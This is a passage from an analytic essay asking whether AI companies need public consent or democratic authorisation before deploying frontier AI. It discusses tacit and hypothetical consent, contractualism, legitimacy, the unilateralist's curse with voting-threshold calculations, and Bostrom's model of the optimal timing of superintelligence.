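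AI companies could try to make the same case, since their models already help many people and their own staff would die along with everyone else if the worst happened. But the risk from AI is much larger. About 1,600 people die on British roads each year, or roughly one in 40,000. The researchers' 5%, spread evenly over fifty years, comes to one in a thousand a year, about forty times as much. The risk is also less reciprocal. A pedestrian endangered by other people's driving may drive to work the next day, but somebody in a poor country endangered by a frontier model can't impose a comparable risk in return and may get very little of the profit. The system could become fairer if the gains spread widely and the people at risk had a say in the limits.

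Hansson's reply therefore justifies allowing driving, but it doesn't obviously justify deploying frontier AI. It also makes the second premise less demanding, since the companies don't need everybody's consent to each small risk if the whole arrangement is fair to the people who live under it.

### Using a chatbot as consent

Some defenders of the companies dispute the third premise. Many millions of people have chosen to use AI systems, often enthusiastically, and this could count as tacit consent, meaning agreement shown through actions rather than words.

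Consent has "a subject, scope and duration", according to an essay published by the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre. Lending someone a car for one errand does not authorise other journeys. Similarly, a person who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday has agreed to that service, and perhaps to having the company process some personal data. They have not agreed to the next model or to an attempt at superintelligence, which may be years away and which they may know nothing about. Closing their account ends the service but does not change the risk from a dangerous model.

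Many users also have little choice. Someone whose employer requires an AI system, or whose competitors all work faster with one, may use it while wishing nobody had built it. Doctors would not accept consent to surgery given under that kind of pressure.

Tacit consent fails for people who don't use AI, since they have done nothing that could count as agreeing to the risk. Nor do they accept it by continuing to live in a society that allows it. David Hume rejected a similar claim about obedience to governments in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He compared it to saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying on it, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. People who want to avoid a risk to the whole world have even less choice, because there is nowhere they can go to escape it.

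Lovely writes of the project to build human-level AI, "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." Torres similarly thinks the public would probably vote to end the whole effort. They may be right, but the polls Torres cites measure whether people dislike or worry about AI, not whether they would ban it. The argument's third premise requires only that nobody has asked the public, which is much easier to establish than how the public would vote.

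### Whether people would agree if asked

A company that lacks actual consent could argue that people would agree if they understood the benefits. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, and medicine relies on it in emergencies. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who is bleeding to death, because nearly everyone would want this and there is no time to ask. But the surgeon may not rely on hypothetical consent when the patient is awake and can be asked. Most of the people whom AI companies put at risk can also be asked, and the companies have had years to do so.

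Some philosophers keep the idea of consent without claiming that anyone has actually agreed. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) defends contractualism, under which an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by someone. Each person's objection counts separately, so many small benefits can't simply add up to outweigh one person's grave loss. Scanlon did not discount that loss by its probability. A low probability mattered mainly because it reduced the care people had to take. An AI developer that had skipped affordable safety work would do badly by this standard, even if the chance of disaster was small.

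Johann Frick takes a different view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He asks how an act changes each person's prospects before anyone knows who will gain or lose. Suppose a virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a one in 1,000 chance of dying. About a thousand children will die if the doctors choose the second vaccine. Frick thinks they may still choose it, because it gives every child better prospects.

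AI might pass this test for some people and fail it for others, unlike the vaccine, which improved every child's prospects. Suppose that deploying a system carries a 5% chance of killing everyone, and otherwise halves each person's chance of dying of disease in the next ten years. A very ill person's chance of dying in that period would fall from 90% to about 48%, while a healthy twenty-year-old's would rise from 1% to about 5.5%.

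A contractualist would then have to compare the two complaints, which may not favour waiting. Not deploying the system lowers the ill person's chance of survival by 42 percentage points, whereas deploying it lowers the young person's by fewer than five. The young person has more years to lose, which narrows the gap between their complaints. The comparison would change again if a later, safer system could bring the same cures, but the ill person might not live to see it.

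Frick's approach also gives an odd result for extinction, because it considers only individual prospects. Each person faces the same one in 1,000 risk of dying whether eight million people will certainly die or there is a one in 1,000 chance that everyone will. Many people think the second is far worse, because nobody would be left, but the approach can't easily explain why.

Adding up everybody's gains and losses is another possible justification, but it can be used to defend almost anything. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a cosmos full of blissful AIs (Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*). Contractualists would reject that trade, since living people could object to dying for the benefit of beings who don't exist yet. The same kind of sum can also support caution. Häggström notes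 that if 10¹⁶ people might live on Earth in future, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated, a one in a million risk of extinction has an expected cost of 10 billion lives. (Häggström has come to see this as an impractical detour, when the people alive today would be reason enough to act.)

The fourth premise is therefore the weakest. The companies haven't shown that their projects improve everyone's prospects, but their critics haven't ruled out such a justification. Whether one exists depends on how likely a disaster is and how large the benefits are, which raises the dispute about the first premise again.

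### A surgeon, a chemical plant and an AI developer

The argument is clearest when one person bears the risk. In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, a diabetic woman of small stature, gave birth in Scotland. Her obstetrician had not told her of the 9 to 10% chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck, because serious injury was unlikely and she might have asked for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was left with severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court found for her in 2015, ruling that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risk. The decision was hers, even if her doctor knew more about childbirth and most births like hers go well. If she had refused a vaginal birth, she would have changed only her own treatment.

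A chemical plant affects a whole town. If each resident had a patient's right to refuse, one person could stop the plant for everybody, including neighbours who wanted the jobs. Under the European Union's Seveso III Directive of 2012, which deals with major industrial accidents, governments must instead give the people affected an early chance to comment on plans for a dangerous new site, and a public authority then decides. A resident who disagrees with the decision can go to court, vote against the councillors or, as a last resort, move away.

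An AI developer's decision may affect the whole world, and nobody can move away to avoid it. If a release required every individual's consent and one person in a million refused, about 8,000 people would refuse, and any one of them could stop it. Häggström, drawing on Hansson, argues that giving everyone a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people and would halt technological progress. If people have less than a veto, some of them face the risk without having agreed to it. Hansson doesn't think this counts as informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

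Häggström concludes that informed consent, as doctors understand it, is the wrong standard for engineering on this scale. He thinks the companies still need democratically legitimate consent from the population as a whole, which would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. In his view, neither condition held in 2025. Most defenders of the argument also end up calling for democratic consent, but this changes the argument. They started from each person's right to refuse, and a majority vote overrides that right for everyone on the losing side.

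### The authority to decide for everyone

The revised argument is about legitimacy, the right to make a decision that binds others, and doesn't depend on AI being deadly. Häggström expects that even successful AI would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, and says that doing this without clear democratic consent looks like an injustice to everyone. A decision that changes so much resembles a law, and people normally expect a legitimate public body to make laws.

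Most of the ideas behind this argument come from three political philosophers. Rost uses their work to ask whether a superintelligent AI could ever govern people legitimately. Applying their work to the company that builds the AI takes an extra step, because a company does not pass laws or run courts.

John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that political power is legitimate only when people exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and that officials must defend important decisions with reasons that citizens of different faiths and outlooks could accept. Torres believes that Altman and Amodei are building superintelligence because they hope to upload human minds and colonise the universe. Torres is guessing at their motives from a handful of remarks, but if the guess is correct, they are pursuing a private vision that most people don't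 share. Rawls would not accept that vision as a reason for imposing the technology on everyone, though better medicine would be a more suitable one.

Philip Pettit's theory fits companies more easily, because it covers private power as well as the state's. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. A person is unfree if someone else can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that never happens, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. A developer may test its models carefully and turn down dangerous projects, but the public is still dominated if the developer alone decides how careful to be. Pettit's remedy is to give people effective ways to contest and control power, without requiring their consent to each use of it.

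In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund describes an "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that superior knowledge gives someone the right to rule. His point answers a common defence of AI companies, which is that they understand the technology better than voters or legislators do. AI researchers may be the best people to say how likely a model is to escape, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to decide how great a risk other people should run. Whether scientists should have to agree that a system is safe is a separate question.

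Lovely uses similar reasoning against Anthropic. The company and a non-profit once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide its model Claude. But Anthropic decided whether to use their answers, and nobody asked them whether the company should build such systems at all. Amodei has said that AI should be "governed by legitimate democratic processes". In a CBS interview in September 2026, he was open to joint oversight by a group of elected governments but said it would take years to arrange. Lovely points out that Amodei also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027, in which case the public would get its say after the most important decision.

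### Whether an ordinary law would be enough

None of these philosophers would make every decision depend on consensus. Rawls asks for general acceptance of the constitution, and a legislature working within it may pass laws that many citizens dislike. Pettit wants people to be able to challenge decisions, and Estlund defends democratic authority over people who disagree with the outcome. If legitimacy is what matters, a simple majority of an elected legislature could authorise a developer to deploy advanced AI, as long as the decision respected basic rights and left the courts and later legislatures able to intervene.

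The United States has done something like this with nuclear power. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress limited how much the industry would have to pay after an accident, to encourage private companies to build reactors. People living near two planned plants in the Carolinas challenged the limit, then $560 million, partly because it might leave them without full compensation. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). The residents had not consented to the risk, and some objected to it, but an elected Congress had weighed it and they had been able to challenge the law in court.

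Congress has not voted on anything comparable for frontier AI. The state laws described earlier require companies to disclose information, but requiring a company to report a danger doesn't necessarily mean approving the danger. A company could reply that in a free country people may do whatever the law doesn't forbid. This is a good answer for most products, but it is less convincing if the company believes its product might kill everyone, because the lack of a prohibition may only mean that legislators have not caught up.

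A better reason to require more than a simple majority is that some uses of AI are irreversible. People who lose an ordinary vote can accept the result partly because they may win the next one and repeal the law, but they could not undo an open-weight release or an extinction. Many constitutions are harder to change than ordinary laws for a related reason. An amendment to the US Constitution, for example, normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. A similar threshold for irreversible uses of AI would fall well short of consensus, because a large minority could still be outvoted, but it would prevent a narrow and perhaps temporary majority from taking the risk on its own.

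The largest gap in the case for a statute is that a legislature represents only its own country. An act of Congress could authorise an American company on behalf of people in the United States, who make up about 4% of the world's population. People in Kenya or Indonesia would face the same risk of extinction without having had a vote. No world legislature exists to pass a law for them, so the nearest substitute is agreement among governments, where each state may have a veto.

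## The argument from error

A requirement for agreement can also protect people from honest mistakes. When several companies or countries can each deploy a dangerous technology alone, the most optimistic of them will probably go first, and it may be optimistic because it has misjudged the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. They argue that bad projects go ahead too often even when everyone wants what is best for the world.

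In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and sprays, lowering the temperature for everybody. A real example is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

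Bidders at auctions face a similar problem, which economists call the winner's curse. Even if the average bidder judges an item's value correctly, the winner is whoever judged it highest, and so tends to pay too much. The more bidders there are, the more likely one of them is to have badly overestimated the value.

### Five actors and a bad project

In the model, *N* actors each consider the same project. Its true value is negative if the project would do more harm than good, but nobody can observe that value directly. Each actor estimates it with a random error, which is as likely to be positive as negative and is independent of the other actors' errors. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is positive.

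If each of *N* actors independently has a probability *p* of mistaking a bad project for a good one, the chance that they all hold back is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Suppose that the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead by mistake only if their error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. With five actors, the chance of a bad launch is 58%, and with twenty it is 97%. (Bostrom and colleagues say that it passes 50% with four actors, but the exact figure is 49.9%.)

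The actors could instead agree to go ahead only if enough of them approve. Under the same assumptions, the five would make these mistakes:

| Approvals needed | Bad project (−1) goes ahead | Good project (+1) fails to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One (each can act alone) | 58% | 0.01% |
| Two | 18% | 0.3% |
| Three (majority) | 3% | 3% |
| Four | 0.3% | 18% |
| Five (unanimity) | 0.01% | 58% |

A majority vote does much better than letting everyone act alone, because two more people have to make the same mistake. Unanimity almost eliminates bad launches, but it blocks the good project 58% of the time, since the most pessimistic actor decides for everybody. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and treat it as the same curse in reverse. Their examples include the veto in the UN Security Council, where some vetoes reflect national interests and others may come from honestly misjudging what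 would help.

Anyone who cites the curse against letting one company launch a model alone therefore has equal reason to object to letting one company block a launch alone. The argument supports deciding as a group, but it gives no special support to a veto for each party.

This symmetry depends on treating both mistakes as equally harmful. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove that the best threshold never becomes looser as wrong approvals become more harmful. With the percentages in the table and equal numbers of good and bad projects, requiring four approvals is better than requiring three if a bad launch does more than about five times as much harm as a good one does good. Requiring all five is best only if that ratio reaches about 150. As in Buchanan and Tullock's model, people who fear extinction can still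 defend a veto by the size of the harm, but if they are wrong about its size, a veto mostly stops good projects.

### Sharing, discounting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less likely to act or block alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to do this.

The actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. If the five in the example acted on the average of their estimates, they would launch the bad project only 1.3% of the time. Averaging works better than a majority vote because it takes into account how good or bad each actor thinks the project is. But sharing takes time, the actors may not know who the others are, and they may still disagree after seeing the same facts. Sharing is also sometimes dangerous. For example, a researcher who has found a cheap way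 to build a dangerous model can't safely ask every other laboratory whether to publish it.

Actors who can't talk to each other can discount their own optimism. A company might reason that if someone else will release a similar model anyway, its own choice changes little. Its choice matters only if all the others hold back, in which case they have probably seen reasons for caution that it has missed. It should therefore ask whether the release still looks good assuming everyone else has decided against it. Careful bidders do something similar when they bid less than they think an item is worth.

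Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious the actors should be if the true values of projects vary around zero as widely as the errors do. A single actor should go ahead with any project that looks better than zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two actors and to 1 for each of four. If four actors follow this rule, the chance that they launch a project worth −1 falls from 50% to about 9%. But they would also miss a project worth +1 about 6% of the time, which would hardly ever happen if they trusted their first impressions. In practice, few people could do this calculation, because they would need to know how many other actors there are and how large everyone's errors tend to be.

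The remaining option is to defer to a group rule, or, in the slogan Bostrom and colleagues offer, to "comply in action, defy in thought". An actor can go on believing that the project is good while accepting that the group has decided against it. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, since the chance of a bad launch would fall to one person's 16%. A majority vote is better because it also corrects individual mistakes. If a vote is impossible, each actor can try to predict how it would go and act accordingly. (Whether everyone affected should have a vote is a separate question.)

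People can also defer to existing laws and customs, or stop work while they agree on new ones. American microbiologists stopped work in 1974, when they suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the following February agreed on safety guidelines. National laws are less useful against global risks. If every AI company obeys the law of its own country, the country whose government is most optimistic about the technology will probably allow it first, and the curse will apply to governments instead of companies.

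### How people behave when one is enough

In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested whether people make these corrections without being told to. They ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges considered scenarios in which any one person could trigger a risky event. Members of the public played economic games with the same structure. Everyone who could act had the same goal but different information about whether acting would serve it.

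In one game, a prize was hidden in one of two boxes, A or B. The group opened box A unless at least one member chose B. Each member received a private hint with a stated reliability and had to decide how reliable a hint favouring B must be before they would choose B. Baldava's *Unilateralist* rebuilt this game as a computer simulation, using approximate formulas fitted to the experimental data. In groups of three, people acted at about 76% confidence, close to the ideal of 75%. In groups of 40, they acted at about 77%, although the ideal was 96%.

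Suppose that hints range evenly from 51% to 100% reliable, and that each of the 40 people opens B if their hint points to B and is at least 77% reliable. When the prize is in A, at least one person will wrongly open B about 90% of the time. If everyone required 96% reliability instead, this would happen about 8% of the time, and when the prize was in B, they would still find it in 98% of rounds. The group loses little by setting the higher threshold because, among 40 people, somebody nearly always gets a very good hint.

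Lewis and colleagues found that people usually go ahead when their own information makes acting look slightly better than not acting, even though others may know more. People also sometimes hold back from something that looks worthwhile because they don't want to be solely responsible for a bad result. The first tendency is usually stronger, so people act too often. Fear of responsibility offsets it when only a few people can act and they know that the stakes are high.

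In Baldava's simulation, raising the prize from one cent to a dollar makes people wait until they are about four percentage points more confident. That leaves groups of three slightly too cautious and groups of 40 still much too bold.

This is mildly encouraging for AI, since only a few companies train frontier models and their leaders know the stakes are high. But a dollar is a poor substitute for a catastrophe or a fortune. An executive may also worry more about being blamed for falling behind than for releasing a dangerous model, because nobody would be left to blame them if the release killed everyone.

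### How well AI companies fit the model

In *The Unilateralist's Curse, An Explanation*, Scher imagines four organisations that can each deploy a powerful AI system but disagree about the chance that it will kill everybody. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute puts the chance at 90%, Anthropic at 10% and OpenAI at 1%, and all three hold back. DeepMind puts it at 0.1%, decides this is low enough, and deploys. The estimates are invented, but the real ones described earlier differ by at least as much. Wide disagreement makes the curse worse. If the errors in the five-actor example were three times as large, the chance of a bad launch would rise from 58% to 90%.

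Real companies differ from the model's actors in several ways, the first being that their errors are not independent. They train similar systems on similar data, read the same research and hire each other's staff, so a danger that one overlooks may escape them all. Correlated errors make the curse milder, but they also make voting less effective against it. If the five actors' errors have a correlation of 0.5 and each can act alone, the bad project goes ahead 41% of the time instead of 58%, because the mistakes tend to coincide. Under a majority vote it goes ahead 11% of the time instead of 3%, and under a unanimity rule 1.5% instead of 0.01%.

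Li and Hai show that adding voters doesn't solve this, because when errors are correlated, a majority vote keeps a minimum error rate however large the committee becomes. That minimum is about 8% in the example. They also measured this correlation among 28 language models, using 174,384 votes on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. It averaged nearly 0.6 for open-weight models from different families. Companies may agree less than language models do, but those that rely on AI to check their safety work could pick up the models' shared mistakes.

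Shared errors also make unanimity weaker evidence than it seems. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) describes a simulation of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in twenty million questions. With a correlation of 0.5, all 14 were wrong about once in 66 questions. A panel of scientists who had all relied on the same safety tests could likewise be unanimous and wrong.

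The model also leaves out companies' desire to make money. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the argument, treats self-interest and general optimism as causes of bad decisions separate from the curse, but they can still make the curse worse. If commercial pressure makes the project look half a unit better to every company, the chance of a bad launch rises from 58% to 84%. A majority vote among the same companies would approve the project 17% of the time instead of 3%, because voting can't cancel a bias that all the voters share. This is a good reason to include people who don't profit from the release in the vote.

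Bostrom and colleagues also assume that a project is equally good or bad whoever carries it out. An AI company may believe that a powerful system would be safer in its own hands than in a rival's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes this belief in a model of the race to human-level AI. In that model, an actor that thinks it is safer than its rival becomes more willing to go first as the expected harm from a catastrophe rises. Evidence of danger would then make such a company hurry, whereas in Bostrom and colleagues' model it would make everyone hold back.

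The number of actors depends on what they are deciding to do. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that only well-resourced states with control over laboratories, data centres and chip factories could develop the first superintelligence, which limits the actors to the United States and its allies, and perhaps China. With two actors, the chance of a bad launch in the example is 29%, about half the figure for five actors. But a company can decide on its own to publish a model's weights, and thousands of people can then each decide whether to retrain the model for some dangerous purpose. At least one of them almost certainly will.

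An open-weight release is also hard to undo. Bostrom and colleagues consider the unilateralist's curse most serious for irreversible actions, though even a reversible mistake can do harm before anyone notices it. A mistaken veto is often reversible because the developer can ask again next year. This difference is a reason to be stricter about open-weight releases than about hosted ones. But asking again has its own risk. If five actors made fresh, independent judgements of the same bad project ten times, a majority would approve it at least once about 27% of the time.

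The companies also differ in how careful they are. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* discusses organisations that campaign for the welfare of AI systems, but its point applies to developers too. Organisations that make more mistakes or tolerate more risk are more likely to act alone, and they may also carry out the project less competently. Better checking would help everyone, even if they still decided separately. If ten organisations each misjudge a hard case 10% of the time, they have a 35% chance of all getting it right. Cutting their error rate to 3% raises this to 74%.

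Some disagreements about AI may not involve error. In another of Scher's examples, all four developers agree that the chance of extinction is 0.1% and that life will otherwise improve greatly. Three refuse to deploy because they care about all the future people who would never exist if humanity went extinct, while the fourth counts only people alive today. A vote cannot make their judgements more accurate, because there is no true value to estimate. It could still be a fair way to settle the matter, but that reason comes from the argument about legitimacy rather than from the curse.

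### The record of people who acted alone

Many people who are now admired ignored what most of their contemporaries thought. Bostrom and colleagues admit that the world might not be better off if everyone had followed their principle in the past. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. In the 2013 version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues also discussed Galileo, who on their principle should perhaps have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped arguing that the Earth goes round the Sun. They called this "embarrassing" for their argument and left Galileo out of the 2016 version.

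They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, especially if the successes were rarer but more spectacular. The voters in Ellsberg's case could also include the American public, who might have wanted to read the papers. And past societies may have been so deferential that the curse helped by pushing them towards a sensible amount of independence. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so that push may no longer be necessary.

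The 2013 version adds that unilateral action may simply have been lucky. The three point out that luck could explain even centuries of progress if the outcomes were not separate bets. If they all depended on whether science and innovation would turn out well, humanity made one large bet and won it. The record would then be much weaker evidence about the next technology than the number of successes suggests.

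*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that people still face pressure to conform because they defer to friends and superiors, and institutions punish dissenters. It says a general principle of conformity would slow progress even more, and recommends arguing from the specific harms of a technology instead. It cites Ignaz Semmelweis, who tried to persuade doctors to wash their hands, Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false.

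These examples don't all count against the curse. Tubman and the slaveholders did not have the same goal, so no vote between them could have revealed a shared good. Petrov refused to pass on a warning that might have started a nuclear war, so he was closer to someone vetoing an irreversible disaster. Semmelweis is the better example for the critics, because doctors had the same aim and most of them were wrong. But a hospital could have tried handwashing and stopped if patients did worse. Commenters on the essay similarly argued that the effects of newer technologies are more global and harder to reverse.

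The principle could also help the wrong people. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues give the example of mafia bosses who can each break up their cartel. Society may be better off if they act on their own judgement and the cartel breaks up. If a few leading AI companies agreed to make release decisions together, they might prevent a reckless launch, but they would also find it easier to protect themselves against competitors and whistleblowers.

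Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks that existing institutions deal with the problem in most areas. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite signs of possible side effects, because many later stages of testing check for them. Markets encourage entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people think are worthless, and most of those who are wrong lose mainly their own and their investors' money. In such cases, early optimism does little damage and sometimes produces something useful.

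According to Armstrong, the curse matters most for new technologies, poorly regulated areas and small chances of extreme harm, and future AI has all three features. AI is more regulated now than in 2016, and American officials have begun to delay some releases, so release no longer depends only on a company's optimism. But a drug trial can stop after the first patients fall ill. The later checks on AI work the same way only if the first serious failure is small enough to survive.

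## The cost of waiting for agreement

A drug trial can stop when the first patients fall ill, but other patients may die while they wait for it to finish. Many opponents of the precondition think its supporters count only the first kind of victim. Written out, their argument has four premises:

1. The precondition requires people's agreement to deploy advanced AI but not to hold it back.
2. Holding it back also does people grave harm, and they haven't consented to that either.
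3. A rule that treats the two harms so differently needs a justification.
4. No justification for it is good enough.

If all four claims are true, agreement shouldn't be a precondition for deployment. Supporters of the precondition can't avoid this conclusion by requiring agreement on waiting too, because people are already waiting while they argue about deployment.

### Agreement to act and agreement to wait

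The philosopher Brian Barry, in *Is Democracy Special?* (1979), imagined five people in a railway compartment with no sign saying whether smoking is allowed. If they must decide unanimously, one objector can prevent smoking when smoking needs everyone's agreement, and one smoker can prevent a ban when the ban does. Whenever they disagree, whoever prefers the starting point gets their way, even though the unanimity rule sounds neutral. In 1975, the political scientist Douglas Rae had made this objection to Buchanan and Tullock's defence of unanimity.

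The advantage shrinks as the rule requires less agreement, and it almost disappears under a simple majority. The first premise is therefore a good reason to avoid vetoes, but it doesn't rule out deciding by vote. It also applies only once a prohibition is in force, because until then the starting point favours developers.

Waiting causes harm. Reason magazine quotes a warning that if people make it harder to try new things, "existing hazards will continue to cause harm". Disease, ageing and accidents kill about 170,000 people a day, and faster medical research might save some of them. But only the deaths that the delayed system would have prevented count against the delay. The Statement on Superintelligence would not restrict ordinary AI, which can continue to speed up medicine.

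This reply works only if officials can draw the line where the Statement does. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to show what the prohibition could look like. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train R1, released in January 2025. The drafters set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they admit that the treaty gives up beneficial AI.

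Some people would also say that a company that releases a deadly system kills people, while a company that waits only lets cancer patients die. Most people think killing is worse than letting die. However, a prohibition goes further than declining to help, because it stops a willing developer from supplying a treatment to a willing patient. The distinction therefore weakens the second premise but doesn't defeat it.

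Whether the different treatment is justified depends largely on how much waiting costs and how much danger it removes.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

The best-known attempt to calculate the harm from waiting is Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The paper surprised many readers because Bostrom helped describe the unilateralist's curse and has spent much of his career warning about extinction. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and considers only the interests of people now alive.

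In the simplest version, people have 40 years left to live on average. A successful superintelligence cures ageing and keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failure kills everybody at once. If *x* is the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

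These figures compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets the risk fall each year as safety research improves. The table gives the delay that maximises life expectancy for people now alive:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
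| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A yearly fall of 10% means that a risk of 50% becomes 45% after a year. Someone with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5% chance each year of dying and missing the cure, so waiting is worthwhile while a year of research removes about that much risk. The longest delays come when research moves at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and people soon have most of the benefit if it is very fast. In the 10% row, the best time to launch is when the risk of killing everyone is still about 19%.

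The results depend heavily on how much people value the distant future. If they discount each later year by 3%, the highest acceptable risk in the launch-or-never version drops from 97% to about 44%. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, the best choice also changes from launching now to never launching. Much of the case for speed therefore depends on giving full weight to centuries of extra life that medicine has not yet made possible.

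People also differ in how long they can wait. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. If the model starts with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, and only life expectancy varies, a person with 10 years left would do best to wait about four months, and a person with 60 years left nearly 13 years. Giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier date. Bostrom also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is one reply to a possible objection that a person of 80 has already had a full life.

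In the more detailed versions, it is best to build the system quickly and then pause before full deployment, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Bostrom assumes that safety improves fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can probably learn more from a finished system than from its predecessors. In one scenario, the best pause is about 15 months, whether the starting risk is 20% or 50%. The Statement, by contrast, would stop people from building the system at all.

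Waiting for superintelligence does less harm as ordinary AI gets better at medicine. If ordinary medicine had already brought the death rate down to that of a healthy 20-year-old before launch, the best pause in the same scenario, at a 50% risk, would be more than six years, or almost 15 with a lower discount rate.

### The patient's wishes and people not yet born

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree first, and he doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of everyone being killed in exchange for a thousand-year life.

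Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar complaint in the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that people want the world not to end and want their children to live happy lives, and that a sum of healthy life-years leaves most of this out. Bostrom replied that a surgical patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it raises the problem of consent again, since the patients here are the world's eight billion people, many of whom feel well and would refuse the surgery.

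The paper's largest omission is future people. Another commenter pointed out that if earlier generations had reasoned the same way, they would have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations. That may be true, but it doesn't establish whether they should. He also says that the paper covers one moral perspective among several, and cites his earlier finding that very long delays can be best if they reduce the risk of extinction.

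*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) considers delay from humanity's standpoint rather than an individual's. People who die during the delay miss the future, but humanity does not, because others will live to see it. The danger of waiting is that something else, such as a pandemic, destroys humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best delay is about 38 years, compared with 9.4 from the individual's standpoint. The risk at launch is then just under 1%, compared with 19%.

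Concern for future generations doesn't make every risk unacceptable. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, since waiting is dangerous too. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argues that the long-term case for delay needs more than utilitarianism. If AI systems replaced humanity and had conscious, happy lives, a strict utilitarian would need some further reason to regret it. Most people have one, because they want human beings to survive.

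### What people can learn by waiting

Opponents of requiring consensus say that nothing justifies treating action and delay differently. The usual answer is that people can reverse a delay but not an action. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher illustrated this with a virgin redwood forest. Loggers who leave it standing this year can still cut it down next year, but nobody can restore it once it is cut. If people will know more next year, keeping the choice open has value beyond that of the forest itself.

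A small invented example shows how much that can matter. Suppose an AI system is ready. If its developer deploys it now, people gain 10 units of benefit this year. Next year, a safe system brings another 90 units, while a catastrophic one costs 1,000 and nobody can switch it off. If the developer waits, people lose the first 10 units but learn which kind of system it is and deploy it only if it is safe. With *p* as the chance of catastrophe, the expected values are:

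- Deploy now: 10 + 90(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*
- Wait: 90(1 − *p*)

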